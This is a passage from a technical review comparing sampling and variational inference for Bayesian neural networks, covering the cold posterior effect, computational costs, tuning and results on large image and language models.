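Yao and colleagues judged similarity to HMC by looking at plots. Judged by average interval width, Bayes by Backprop would do well on the cubic curve (3.24 against HMC's 3.09), but an average can hide intervals that are too wide near the data and too narrow in the gap. Yao and colleagues also started three of the variational methods at the mean of the HMC samples. The results hardly changed, so poor optimisation does not seem to explain the variational methods' errors.

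### The cold posterior effect

Temperature changes the distribution that a method is trying to approximate. With temperature $T$, the target is

$$p_T(w|D) \propto \big[p(D|w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

At $T = 0.1$, every training example counts ten times, and the variance of a Gaussian prior shrinks by a factor of ten. As $T$ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on its highest peak, and the method becomes ordinary training with weight decay.

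Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the weights of a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on IMDB. They used a form of SGHMC with cyclical step sizes and a preconditioner, which collected 27 networks over 1,500 passes through the data on CIFAR-10. At temperature $T = 1$, the averaged prediction was worse than that of one ordinarily trained network on both tasks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log-likelihood improved markedly below $T = 0.1$ and stayed better down to 0.0001. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect. It suggests that a better approximation of the posterior may give worse predictions.

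They checked several ways in which the sampler could be at fault:

- **Missing accept-reject test.** They generated data from small networks drawn from the prior, where $T = 1$ must be best on average. Their sampler agreed with HMC, and both did best at $T = 1$.
- **Minibatch noise.** A temperature below 1 was best at every batch size from 32 to 256.
- **Too few samples.** They extrapolated the log-likelihood to an infinite number of samples, and the gain was too small to make $T = 1$ competitive.
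- **Prior variance.** The effect appeared at every variance they tried.

The first check used networks with ten units per layer, so it gives only weak assurance about the image classifier. Izmailov and colleagues point out that a lower temperature would also partly correct the excess spread that finite steps and minibatch noise cause.

The effect may also partly explain earlier successes of sampling. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work with good results from Bayesian deep learning at $T = 1$. The preconditioned Langevin sampler described earlier ran at $T = 1/\sqrt{N}$ because of a programming mistake. Zhang and colleagues' original code for cyclical sampling also inadvertently used a low temperature, $T = 1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 0.0045, and they later added a study of temperature.

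### Data augmentation and other explanations

Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 code with and without data augmentation, and with either batch normalisation or filter response normalisation, which normalises each image separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T = 1$ | Accuracy at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% |
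| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| Filter response | No | 84.27% | 80.84% |

Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it under every normalisation tested, and the log-likelihood followed the same pattern. Wenzel and colleagues had already tested a network without augmentation or batch normalisation and tentatively concluded that the cold posterior effect remained. Izmailov and colleagues read the same experiment as showing near-optimal results at $T = 1$. On IMDB, they could not reproduce the effect with Wenzel and colleagues' code, and their own HMC runs had the best accuracy and log-likelihood at $T = 1$ among temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Still, the best result in the table comes from combining augmentation with a cold posterior, so a practitioner who wants accuracy has reason to use both.

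Augmentation matters because it makes the likelihood undercount the data. The sampler gets a new crop or flip of each image on every pass, but the likelihood still counts 50,000 examples. The crops carry more information than the originals alone, though less than the same number of new photographs. Lowering the temperature raises the effective count. Bachmann and colleagues developed this argument in 2022, and an earlier team had chosen $T = 1/5$ for much the same reason.

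The likelihood may also be wrong. Nearly every CIFAR-10 label is correct, but the usual likelihood does little to favour networks that are sure of the labels. On a single image, a network that gives the right class a probability of 0.9 has a likelihood only 10% lower than one that gives it a probability of 1. At $T = 0.1$ the ratio of their likelihoods becomes $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so the posterior favours the confident network much more strongly. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2022 that the standard likelihood overstates the noise in the labels. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), modelling that noise correctly removes only part of the effect.

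*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors alone, so augmentation is not the only sufficient cause. Curation here means selecting clear examples when building a data set. If a data set keeps only images on which three labellers independently agree, the probability of the recorded label is the cube of one labeller's probability, which is equivalent to $T = 1/3$ on the likelihood.

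*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold posterior effect only if the posterior at $T = 1$ underfits, and that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior. For example, if a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, setting $T = 0.5$ squares these to 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 0.82. Dividing by 0.82 gives a proper likelihood of 0.988 and 0.012, and the factor 0.82 moves into the prior. For a network that gives 0.5 to each class, the factor is only 0.5, so the new prior gives more weight to networks that are confident on the training inputs. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected an earlier claim that changing the likelihood alone was enough, which is consistent with this result because the prior changes too.

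Colder posteriors also did better outside classification in *Priors Matter* (2025), when a Bayesian network learned to play simple video games by reinforcement learning. In that setting, uncertainty guides what the system tries next.

### A down-weighted KL term is a temperature

Down-weighting the KL term, as mentioned earlier, gives a cold posterior. Rewriting the objective with a factor $\beta$ on that term shows which kind:

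$$\beta\,\text{KL}[q\,\|\,p(w)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D|w)] = \beta\Big(\text{KL}[q\,\|\,p(w)] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D|w)^{1/\beta}\big]\Big)$$

The factor outside the brackets does not change which $q$ is best. The expression inside the brackets is the ordinary negative ELBO for a likelihood raised to the power $1/\beta$, so $\beta$ is a temperature. It applies only to the likelihood, whereas the samplers' $T$ also applies to the prior. This difference matters for weights that the data do not determine. The table shows the posterior variance of a single weight with a Gaussian prior of variance 1, in a model where the posterior is also Gaussian.

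| | Temperature 1 | 0.01 on likelihood and prior | 0.01 on likelihood only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data carry 99 times as much information as the prior | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Data carry no information about the weight | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

The two kinds of cooling agree for well-determined weights, but only the samplers' version removes the uncertainty in undetermined weights. Large networks have many such weights, so two studies that both report a temperature of 0.01 may be approximating very different distributions.

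Wenzel and colleagues list KL weights from earlier variational papers that range from 1/2 down to 0.00001. A sampler at $T = 1$ counts each example once, while a variational method at $\beta = 0.1$ counts it ten times, so if the variational method predicts better, the reason may be the temperature and not the approximation. The mismatch can also favor sampling. Cyclical sampling at $T = 1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$ counted each example 224 times, which would give it an advantage over a variational fit with $\beta = 1$. Even Seligmann and colleagues' comparison with HMC has this kind of mismatch, since they multiplied the KL term of Bayes by Backprop by 0.2 and the HMC samples are at $T = 1$.

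Using the same temperature for both methods does not remove every difficulty in comparing them, because mean-field inference can need cooling for reasons that do not apply to sampling. The earlier example with two correlated weights showed that cooling can correct its excess uncertainty on familiar inputs while making it more overconfident on others. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* proves that, in linear regression, mean-field inference is too uncertain on average for test inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

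Recent evidence fits this account. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers without data augmentation at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. The cold posterior effect was pronounced for Bayes by Backprop and IVON. It was weaker for methods that train several networks and push them apart, and these methods also predicted better overall. They did not test minibatch samplers, and they chose each method's settings by validation accuracy, which may favour low temperatures because accuracy does not measure uncertainty.

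### Priors and tuning

Some choices of prior help one family of methods more than the other. Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, improved minibatch samplers and reduced their cold posterior effect, but hardly affected mean-field inference. A comparison that uses only a Gaussian prior may therefore understate how well samplers can perform, while a heavy-tailed prior may give them an advantage that has little to do with how well they approximate a posterior. However, Cheng and colleagues later found that replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace, Cauchy or Student-t prior made almost no difference to any of their methods.

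Tuning effort can also bias a comparison. Izmailov and colleagues tuned the prior variance for HMC and SGLD on validation data but fixed it for mean-field inference, which is one source of the unequal priors on IMDB described earlier. Sheinkman and Wade had to use different starting points in their mean-field fits for two-layer and three-layer networks because the fits otherwise failed. HMC failed from a starting point that the deeper mean-field fits needed.

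A fair comparison of a sampler and a variational method should hold these things fixed:

- the network, the training data and any augmentation;
- the prior on the weights and on the noise, with equal effort spent on tuning it;
- the temperature, including whether it applies to the prior, or else a separately tuned temperature for each method if the aim is only good predictions;
- the number of starting points and of sampled networks;
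- the computing budget;
- the score used for tuning and the score used for the final result, with distance from a reference posterior if the claim is about inference.

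## What does each method cost?

Comparing methods at the same computing budget means counting training, disk space, prediction time and the trial runs needed to find good settings, because a sampler and a variational fit differ in all of these.

### Training

Izmailov and colleagues reported how many passes through the training data each method took in their CIFAR-10 comparison. A pass takes roughly the same amount of computation for every method, because most of the work is one forward and one backward calculation per image.

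| Method | Passes through the data | Relative to one network |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 500 | 1 |
| Mean-field inference | 800 | 1.6 |
| One SGLD chain | 10,000 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 25,000 | 50 |
| Three HMC chains | about 61 million | about 122,000 |

The mean-field figure includes the 500 passes that trained its starting network. The HMC figure covers three chains of 290 samples each, with 70,248 gradient steps per sample. Izmailov and colleagues also give a total of 50 million steps, which matches the count without the 50 samples they discarded from each chain. One HMC sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's AI chips, so a chain took about 12 days. The other methods ran on eight chips.

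The SGLD chain used 12.5 times as much computation as the mean-field fit, but that ratio depends on the choice to run the chain for 10,000 passes. Izmailov and colleagues did not tune the length of training for any of these methods. Zhang and colleagues ran their cyclical chains for 200 passes, and Wenzel and colleagues ran theirs for 1,500. A sampler has no natural stopping point, so the computation it uses depends on how long the user runs it.

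Full-data samplers are also slow on small problems. In Sheinkman and Wade's curve-fitting experiments, one HMC run on a 20-unit network took as long as 35 mean-field fits. Fitting ten times from different starting points improved mean-field coverage in the same experiments, and would take less than a third as long as one HMC run. Going from one hidden layer to six made HMC more than 15 times slower with ReLU units and more than 30 times slower with sigmoid units. Some of that slowdown comes from running 5,000 iterations for six layers and 2,000 for one.

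Variational inference loses its speed advantage if it stops assuming that the weights are independent. Sheinkman and Wade estimate that fitting a Gaussian with all correlations to their wider networks would take at least a hundred times as long as HMC. Their widest network has 6,001 weights, so the covariance matrix has about 18 million separate entries.

### Has sampling caught up?

Starting chains at trained networks has narrowed the gap. Sommer and Rügamer write that sampling now takes about as long as the training before it, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long. Their evidence includes the pSMILE experiments by Sommer and colleagues, in which sampling took about 10% longer than training for an image classifier with 11.2 million weights and about 2.6 times as long as training for a language model with 10.8 million weights. Including the initial training, a chain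 therefore took 2.1 times as long as training one ordinary network for the classifier and 3.6 times as long for the language model, compared with 1.6 times for the mean-field fit in the table.

These chains took little compute mainly because they were short. Each image chain ran for 15,000 steps with batches of 512 images. Even at two gradients per step, that is about 300 passes through the data, compared with 10,000 for Izmailov and colleagues' SGLD chain. A short chain explores less of the posterior, and running time alone cannot show whether it explored enough. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence with a realistic amount of compute, but argue that sampling still gives a better approximation than a rigid family of distributions.

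Better samplers have helped too. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) replaced the No-U-Turn Sampler with full-data constant-energy sampling and reported speedups of up to a factor of ten. The number of gradients the No-U-Turn Sampler needs per sample varies during the run, and it often uses more than 90,000 in the warm-up alone. The constant-energy sampler always uses two per step, so the user knows the total in advance. Its 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning and 10,000 steps of sampling take 120,000 gradients per chain. That is practical for a thousand rows of tabular data, where a full-data gradient takes very little time, but on CIFAR-10 it would be 240 times as many passes over the data as ordinary training.

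Sommer and Rügamer also timed the methods in the airfoil experiment described earlier, which used about 1,500 measurements and a network with about 700 weights. On ten processor cores, the 35-member ensemble that matched one warm-started chain took longer to train than the chain took to run.

This comparison favours sampling, but it has limits. Sommer and Rügamer gave the extra computing time to the ensemble, the strongest competitor, but not to mean-field inference, which also improves when several fits are combined. Running times for 700 weights are also weak evidence about networks thousands of times larger. Finally, Sommer and Rügamer are advocates, since their paper urges the field to move to sampling.

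In a more cautious software paper from the same group, *bde*, Arvanitis, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026) concede that even highly optimised Bayesian deep ensembles generally need more computation than methods based on optimisation. This must be true when both use the same number of starting points, because each warm-started chain requires training one ensemble member and then sampling as well.

### Storage

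The clearest advantage of variational inference is that it uses less disk space. The image classifier in the pSMILE experiments has 11.2 million weights of 4 bytes each.

| What is on disk | Size |
|---|---|
| One network | 45 MB |
| A mean-field fit (a mean and a standard deviation per weight) | 90 MB |
| 100 sampled networks | 4.5 GB |
| 1,000 sampled networks | 45 GB |

The mean-field file stays at 90 MB no matter how many networks are drawn from it, whereas a sampler's output is a list of networks, so it grows with every sample.

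For small networks, the difference in storage hardly matters. Ten thousand samples of the 700-weight airfoil network take 28 MB, but a thousand samples of an 8-billion-weight language model would take 32 TB. Sommer and Rügamer suggest sampling only some of the weights of such a model and keeping the rest fixed. In one experiment they cite, the sampler varied 218 million of 8 billion weights. A thousand samples would take about 0.9 TB, plus a single copy of the fixed weights.

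The order can reverse for memory during training. The Adam optimiser stores two running averages alongside each parameter it trains. Bayes by Backprop has two parameters per weight, so with Adam it stores six numbers per weight. IVON stores only three. SGLD stores just the weight, while pSMILE stores at least four numbers because it also tracks the direction of travel and the mean and standard deviation of the gradient. These counts exclude the gradients and the layers' outputs, which every method needs.

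### Prediction

Both methods need one forward pass per sampled network, so predictions take the same compute if they use the same number of networks. In practice, samplers tend to use more. In Izmailov and colleagues' comparison, each SGLD chain supplied 900 networks and the mean-field fit supplied 50. According to Sommer and Rügamer, predicting with recent sets of sampled networks can take up to about 1,000 times as long as predicting with a single network, even when the work is spread over ten processor cores. They regard prediction time, rather than training, as the main practical obstacle to sampling.

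Samplers need more networks partly because successive samples resemble each other. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues tuned their sampler so that every ten samples would be worth about one independent sample. Suppose the sampled networks' probabilities for some class have a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of 1,000 such samples, worth about 100 independent ones, then has a typical error of $0.1/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$. For the same spread, the average of 50 independent draws from a mean-field fit would have a typical error of 0.014, using a twentieth of the forward passes. However, more mean-field draws only bring the average closer to the fitted Gaussian's prediction, which may differ from the posterior's.

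### Thinning and distillation

The simplest way to reduce both storage and prediction time is thinning, or keeping only every tenth or hundredth sample. This loses little if neighbouring samples are nearly the same. For example, in a chain of 10,000 steps on the 11.2-million-weight classifier, the class probability might have a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, 0.81 over two steps, and so on.

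| Samples kept | Disk space | Worth in independent samples | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 448 GB | 526 | 0.0044 |
| Every 10th | 45 GB | 483 | 0.0046 |
| Every 100th | 4.5 GB | 100 | 0.0100 |

Keeping every tenth sample cuts storage and prediction time by 90% and barely affects the average, but keeping every hundredth sample more than doubles the error. In the pSMILE image experiments, Sommer and colleagues kept every hundredth of 10,000 steps in each of eight chains. That left 800 networks, which take up about 36 GB instead of the 3.6 TB needed for the full set.

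Thinning affects estimates of rare outcomes more than estimates of the average. With 100 samples, only about one network falls in the most extreme 1% of predictions, which is too few for a good estimate. Thinning also removes information about how the chain moved, which researchers need to check whether it had converged.

Sommer and Rügamer recommend saving most or all samples, except for extremely large networks, and reducing them afterwards, because disk space is cheap and a program can write samples to disk while the sampler keeps running. This reduction, called distillation, replaces a large set of samples with a smaller, more informative one. One way to do this is to select and weight networks so that their weighted average reproduces the average of the full set. Another is to train a generative model that produces new weight settings. Distillation could also correct how much weight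 each mode gets, which parallel chains can get wrong.

These methods are still at an early stage, and Sommer and Rügamer list them as a research priority. What a distilled set preserves depends on what it was built to match, so a set that reproduces the average prediction may not reproduce the disagreement between networks. In the extreme case, a single network trained to output the average would provide no measure of epistemic uncertainty, because there would be no other networks to compare it with.

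Variational inference needs no such step. The user can draw 10 networks from the same file for a quick answer or 500 for a more careful one.

### Tuning

A method that needs little compute per run can still need a lot in total if it takes many runs to find settings that work. For samplers, the most important setting is the step size. In the language-model experiment, Sommer and colleagues trained four networks and ran one chain from each, using four different step sizes. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model leaves for the next character. Lower perplexity is better. Without sampling, the four networks scored between 4.42 and 4.50.

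| Step size | SGHMC | pSMILE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 4.37 | 4.35 |
| 0.00002 | 4.34 | 4.35 |
| 0.0002 | 4.26 | 4.30 |
| 0.002 | 10.90 | 4.45 |

SGHMC had the best score in the table at a step size of 0.0002, but at 0.002 its accuracy fell to 15%, compared with 55% for the networks it started from. The automatic step-size control in pSMILE prevented that failure but does not remove the need for tuning. On an image classifier with 22 million weights, pSMILE was the best method at an initial step size of 0.15, but at 0.20 its test log-likelihood was lower than the plain ensemble's.

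Sommer and colleagues recommend using very short chains to try step sizes across three or four orders of magnitude, starting near the optimiser's final learning rate. Five trial chains, each a tenth of the full length, would add half the computation of a sampling run. They also suggest using about half as much computation for sampling as for training, which is less than they used in either of their large experiments.

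Batch size matters for samplers because it changes the amount of gradient noise, which in turn changes the best step size. Two studies disagree on which batch size is best, probably because they held different quantities fixed. Sommer and colleagues found that larger batches helped on a small image network, with diminishing returns, but they fixed the number of steps, so larger batches used more computation. Izmailov and colleagues fixed the number of passes through the data, which gave smaller batches more steps, and got their best results for every method from the smallest batch they tried, 80 images.

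Mean-field inference also needs a learning rate and two settings of its own, one of which is the initial variance of the weights. Izmailov and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and chose 0.01, the smallest, so an even smaller value might have worked better. IVON is similarly sensitive to its starting value, and a poor one left it at chance accuracy in the test described earlier.

The other setting is the weight on the KL term, which acts as a temperature. Choosing the weight with the best validation score may therefore give good predictions from a distribution far from the posterior at temperature 1.

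Trial runs take less computation for mean-field inference than for SGLD when mean-field inference starts from a trained network, because every trial can reuse that network. With Izmailov and colleagues' training lengths, five mean-field trials would take 1,500 passes, while five full-length SGLD chains would take 50,000. Warm-started chains can also reuse their starting networks.

Software removes some of this work. Sommer and Rügamer list several packages for minibatch samplers, including posteriors, Fortuna, JaxSGMC and SGMCMCJax, but say that these methods remain hard to use because they are sensitive to their settings. The bde package automates warm-started, full-data sampling for tabular data and works with the Python library scikit-learn. In Arvanitis and colleagues' example, a few lines of code train eight small networks, run 5,000 warm-up steps from each, and keep every tenth of 200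 samples per chain, which leaves 160 networks. Sommer and Rügamer also report that, after sampling, practitioners have few good options for storing large sets of samples, compressing them and using them to make predictions.

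## Which does better on networks with millions of weights or more?

Neither sampling nor variational inference has a clear lead on networks with more than about a million weights. Both have given better predictions than ordinary training at this scale, but the best results for each come from separate studies. In most of these studies, the method's developers also ran the tests and chose the methods to compare against. The few direct comparisons either use older methods or tune one side more than the other.

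### Samplers against deep ensembles

Sommer and colleagues tested minibatch samplers on two image networks. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier with 11.2 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They also trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with 22 million weights on Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs in ten classes. Every chain started from a trained network, and the deep ensemble had as many networks as the samplers had chains, eight on CIFAR-10 and four on Imagenette.

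The table gives the test log-likelihood, accuracy and Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), so lower is better. For example, predicting 0.8 for the right class and 0.2 for one other class scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

| Network | Method | Log-likelihood | Accuracy | Brier score |
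|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 90.0% | 0.155 |
| ResNet-18 | SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.0% | 0.139 |
| ResNet-18 | Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.4% | 0.126 |
| ResNet-18 | pSMILE | −0.260 | 91.4% | 0.126 |
| Vision transformer | Deep ensemble | −0.986 | 76.9% | 0.337 |
| Vision transformer | SGHMC | −0.784 | 75.8% | 0.344 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclical SGLD | −0.782 | 76.4% | 0.333 |
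| Vision transformer | pSMILE | −0.771 | 77.3% | 0.311 |

All the samplers had a higher log-likelihood than the ensemble on both networks. On CIFAR-10, the constant-energy sampler pSMILE did no better than cyclical SGLD, which dates from 2019. Their log-likelihoods differed by 0.001, which is less than the variation between runs (0.005 for cyclical SGLD and 0.002 for pSMILE). Cyclical SGLD got some extra steps for its exploration phases, though.

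On the vision transformer, pSMILE had the best score on all three measures, but its lead depends on the step size. The table shows each sampler at the best of the four or five settings that Sommer and colleagues tried. When each sampler used its second-best setting, pSMILE had a worse log-likelihood (−0.893) than cyclical SGLD (−0.812) and SGHMC (−0.789). SGHMC and cyclical SGLD had lower accuracy than the ensemble on this network, so they improved the probabilities but not the predicted classes.

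The single-chain results separate the benefit of sampling from the benefit of using several starting points. The second row below is the 10.8-million-weight language model from the previous section, scored by perplexity (lower is better). The samples come from pSMILE, and "several" means eight starting points on CIFAR-10 and four for the language model.

| | One network | One chain | Several networks | Several chains |
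|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, log-likelihood | −0.439 | −0.355 | −0.303 | −0.260 |
| Language model, perplexity | 5.04 | 4.78 | 4.45 | 4.30 |

In both cases, an ensemble of networks without sampling did better than a single sampled chain, and sampling around each network in the ensemble improved results further, but by less. Part of that further gain may come from extra computation, because running eight chains on CIFAR-10 takes about as much computation as training 17 ordinary networks, and Sommer and colleagues compared the chains with an ensemble of only eight networks.

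*Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024) introduces a better order for a sampler to use minibatches in. Ordinary samplers draw each minibatch at random. This method splits the training set into minibatches, goes through them once in a random order, and then goes through them again in reverse. With three minibatches, the order is 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. Each pass uses every example once, so much of the minibatch noise cancels over the pass. Some error remains because the weights move during the pass, and the reverse pass cancels part of it.

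For a network with $d$ weights and a step size $h$, the sampling bias is provably at most on the order of $h^2\sqrt{d}$. Halving the step size therefore cuts the bound to a quarter, whereas with randomly drawn minibatches the bias only halves. The proof assumes that the posterior has a single smooth peak, which is false for a neural network as a whole but may be roughly true around one mode.

Paulin and colleagues used the sampler to explore individual modes of image classifiers. They report significantly better calibration than two non-variational methods, ordinary training and stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from late in training into one network. Sommer and Rügamer give figures for a network with 73 million weights, where the negative log-likelihood fell from 0.56 to 0.31 and the calibration error from 0.014 to 0.005. They label the task as CIFAR-10, but this may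 be wrong, because Paulin and colleagues describe tests on clothing images, celebrity faces and chest X-rays.

### Variational training from scratch

The largest variational results come from Shen and colleagues, who developed the optimiser IVON. The table compares IVON, averaging 64 sampled networks, with one network trained by stochastic gradient descent. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version.

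| Network and data | Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (26 million weights), ImageNet | Ordinary training | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| | IVON | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-18 (11 million), TinyImageNet | Ordinary training | 61.4% | 1.811 | 0.138 |
| | IVON | 62.7% | 1.528 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 (11 million), CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 74.5% | 1.083 | 0.113 |
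| | IVON | 75.1% | 0.912 | 0.021 |

IVON improved accuracy by about one percentage point, but it reduced calibration error by 42% on ImageNet and by more than 80% on the two smaller data sets. An IVON run takes about as long as an Adam run.

Shen and colleagues also trained three language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on about 49 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Compared with AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, IVON lowered the perplexity on held-out text from 18.1 to 17.9 for the model with 125 million weights, from 14.5 to 14.1 for 355 million, and from 13.0 to 12.6 for 773 million. Some of the difference may come from tuning, because Shen and colleagues chose IVON's settings with a grid search on a smaller model but took AdamW's from earlier work.

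These language-model results mainly show that IVON is a good optimiser. Averaging the predictions of sampled models lowered perplexity further only with more than eight samples, and lower perplexity does not show that the fitted distribution is close to the posterior. The results do show, however, that variational training can work on large networks, which had been doubted.

Shen and colleagues did not include samplers in these tests or in their main comparison of Bayesian methods, which used a network of 272,000 weights. In that comparison, five IVON fits combined were more accurate than a deep ensemble of five networks (94.4% against 93.6%) but had a higher calibration error (0.029 against 0.014). As in the competition described earlier, the best variational result came from combining several fits.

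### Direct comparisons

Three studies compare a sampler with a variational method on networks of more than ten million weights. In each row below, both methods use the same network and data.

| Network and data | Sampler | Variational method | Accuracy, sampler | Accuracy, variational | Log-likelihood, sampler | Log-likelihood, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | pSMILE | IVON | 88.6% | 87.4% | −0.355 | −1.616 |
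| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Minibatch MCMC | Mean-field | 84.8% | 82.6% | −0.523 | −0.632 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Minibatch MCMC | Mean-field | 58.4% | 51.5% | −1.742 | −1.874 |
| ResNet-101 (43 million weights), pets | SGLD | Mean-field | 90.6% | 90.9% | −0.305 | −0.310 |
| Vision transformer (305 million), pets | SGLD | Mean-field | 91.4% | 92.1% | −0.265 | −0.252 |

The first row comes from the appendix of the pSMILE paper, which compared one chain with one IVON fit. IVON's log-likelihood is suspiciously low. The network typically gave the correct class a probability of only about 20%, even though it chose the right class 87% of the time. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, IVON reached −0.912 with a network of the same size on CIFAR-100, a harder task with ten times as many classes. Sommer and colleagues ran IVON with the default settings of its published code and suggestions from the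 IVON paper, but searched step sizes across five or six orders of magnitude for the samplers. IVON's low score is probably due more to its settings than to variational inference.

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around a trained network using the curvature of the loss. In the same test, it had the highest accuracy of the single-mode methods (89.2%), but its log-likelihood (−0.453) was worse than every sampler's.

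The second and third rows come from *Flat Posterior Does Matter For Bayesian Model Averaging* (Lim, Yeom and colleagues, 2024). The sampler had better accuracy and log-likelihood than mean-field inference on both data sets, but mean-field inference had a lower calibration error on CIFAR-100 (0.037 compared with 0.090). The sampler and the mean-field method are both basic versions, following papers from 2011 and 2015.

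Lim and colleagues' study aimed to promote a third method, which can be added to either family. It favours flat regions of weight space, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. At each step it finds a nearby distribution, as measured by KL divergence, with a higher loss, then updates the current distribution with the gradient computed there. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of mean-field inference from 82.6% to 85.3% and that of the sampler from 84.8% to 87.0%. Mean-field inference with the added method overtook the unmodified sampler, so the training objective mattered about as much as the choice between the two families. On CIFAR-100, mean-field inference with the added method reached 54.5%, below the unmodified sampler's 58.4%.

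The last two rows are from Kim's paper on score-based variational inference. Kim adapted publicly available trained networks to four small image data sets: pets, flowers, aircraft and textures. Two networks and four data sets give eight comparisons between plain SGLD and mean-field inference with the usual ELBO. Mean-field inference had the lower error in seven and the better log-likelihood in five, while SGLD had the lower calibration error in seven. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

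Kim's own method had the lowest error and calibration error in all eight cases, and the best log-likelihood in six. For the vision transformer on the flower images, its calibration error was 0.008, compared with 0.158 for both SGLD and ordinary mean-field inference. Like ordinary mean-field inference, Kim's method uses an independent Gaussian for each weight, so better optimisation can improve the uncertainty estimates of a mean-field fit without a richer family of distributions. Kim did not compare the method with newer samplers, deep ensembles or IVON.

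In a fourth study, *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) varied the temperature while training a text classifier with 2.7 million weights on the IMDB film reviews. They gave every method the same prior and ran each one five times. Mean-field inference did much better at temperatures below 1, whereas SGHMC did almost as well at 1 as at lower temperatures. At its best temperatures, each method clearly beat ordinary training with weight decay. Duffield and colleagues conclude that the cold posterior effect comes mostly from crude approximations. Their results also mean that a comparison at temperature 1 would favour SGHMC, while one at each method's best temperature could turn out differently.

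None of these studies gives a current sampler and a current variational optimiser the same computing budget and amount of tuning. Sommer and colleagues come closest, but they did not tune IVON as thoroughly as the samplers or report how much computation it used. Kim timed the variational methods but not SGLD. A fair test would compare several warm-started chains, several tuned IVON fits and a deep ensemble, all with the same computing budget.

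### Fine-tuning language models

Sampling all the weights of a language model, or fitting a distribution over them, is often impractical, so most Bayesian work on these models starts from a trained model and treats only some weights as uncertain. Shen and colleagues, however, fine-tuned all 440 million weights of the language model DeBERTa on eight language-understanding tasks, using both IVON and AdamW. IVON scored higher than AdamW on six tasks, lower on one and the same on the other. DeBERTa's developers had published AdamW scores at least as high as IVON's on all eight tasks, but Shen and colleagues could not reproduce them. They also predicted with IVON's mean weights alone, so the experiment tests IVON as an optimiser and not its uncertainty estimates.

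Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion weights, on science textbooks. They sampled only the last attention layer, which has 218 million weights, by running ten SGHMC chains in parallel and keeping the last sample of each. They asked the model for the last word of 100 scientific statements, in English and in Samoan translation. Samoan did not appear in the textbooks, so a good measure of uncertainty should be higher for the Samoan statements.

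They scored this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen English one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Measure of uncertainty | AUROC | Loss on English statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | Total | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| One fine-tuned model | Total | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten SGHMC chains | Total | 0.90 | 4.4 |
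| Ten SGHMC chains | Epistemic | 0.95 | 4.4 |

The sampled models detected the unfamiliar language better than the single fine-tuned model but predicted the English words slightly worse. The experiment did not include a plain ensemble of ten fine-tuned models, which could also have measured epistemic uncertainty through disagreement between its members. Duffield and colleagues note that the noise that separates their chains from a plain ensemble becomes very small on large data sets. A single long SGHMC chain did not improve the epistemic measure, probably because it stayed in one mode, so the benefit may come from the ten separate runs rather than from sampling.

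Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the number of trainable weights much further. An adapter keeps the original weight matrix fixed and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, there are 65,536 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. A Gaussian over so few weights is easy to store, and a thousand samples of them would take about 260 MB.

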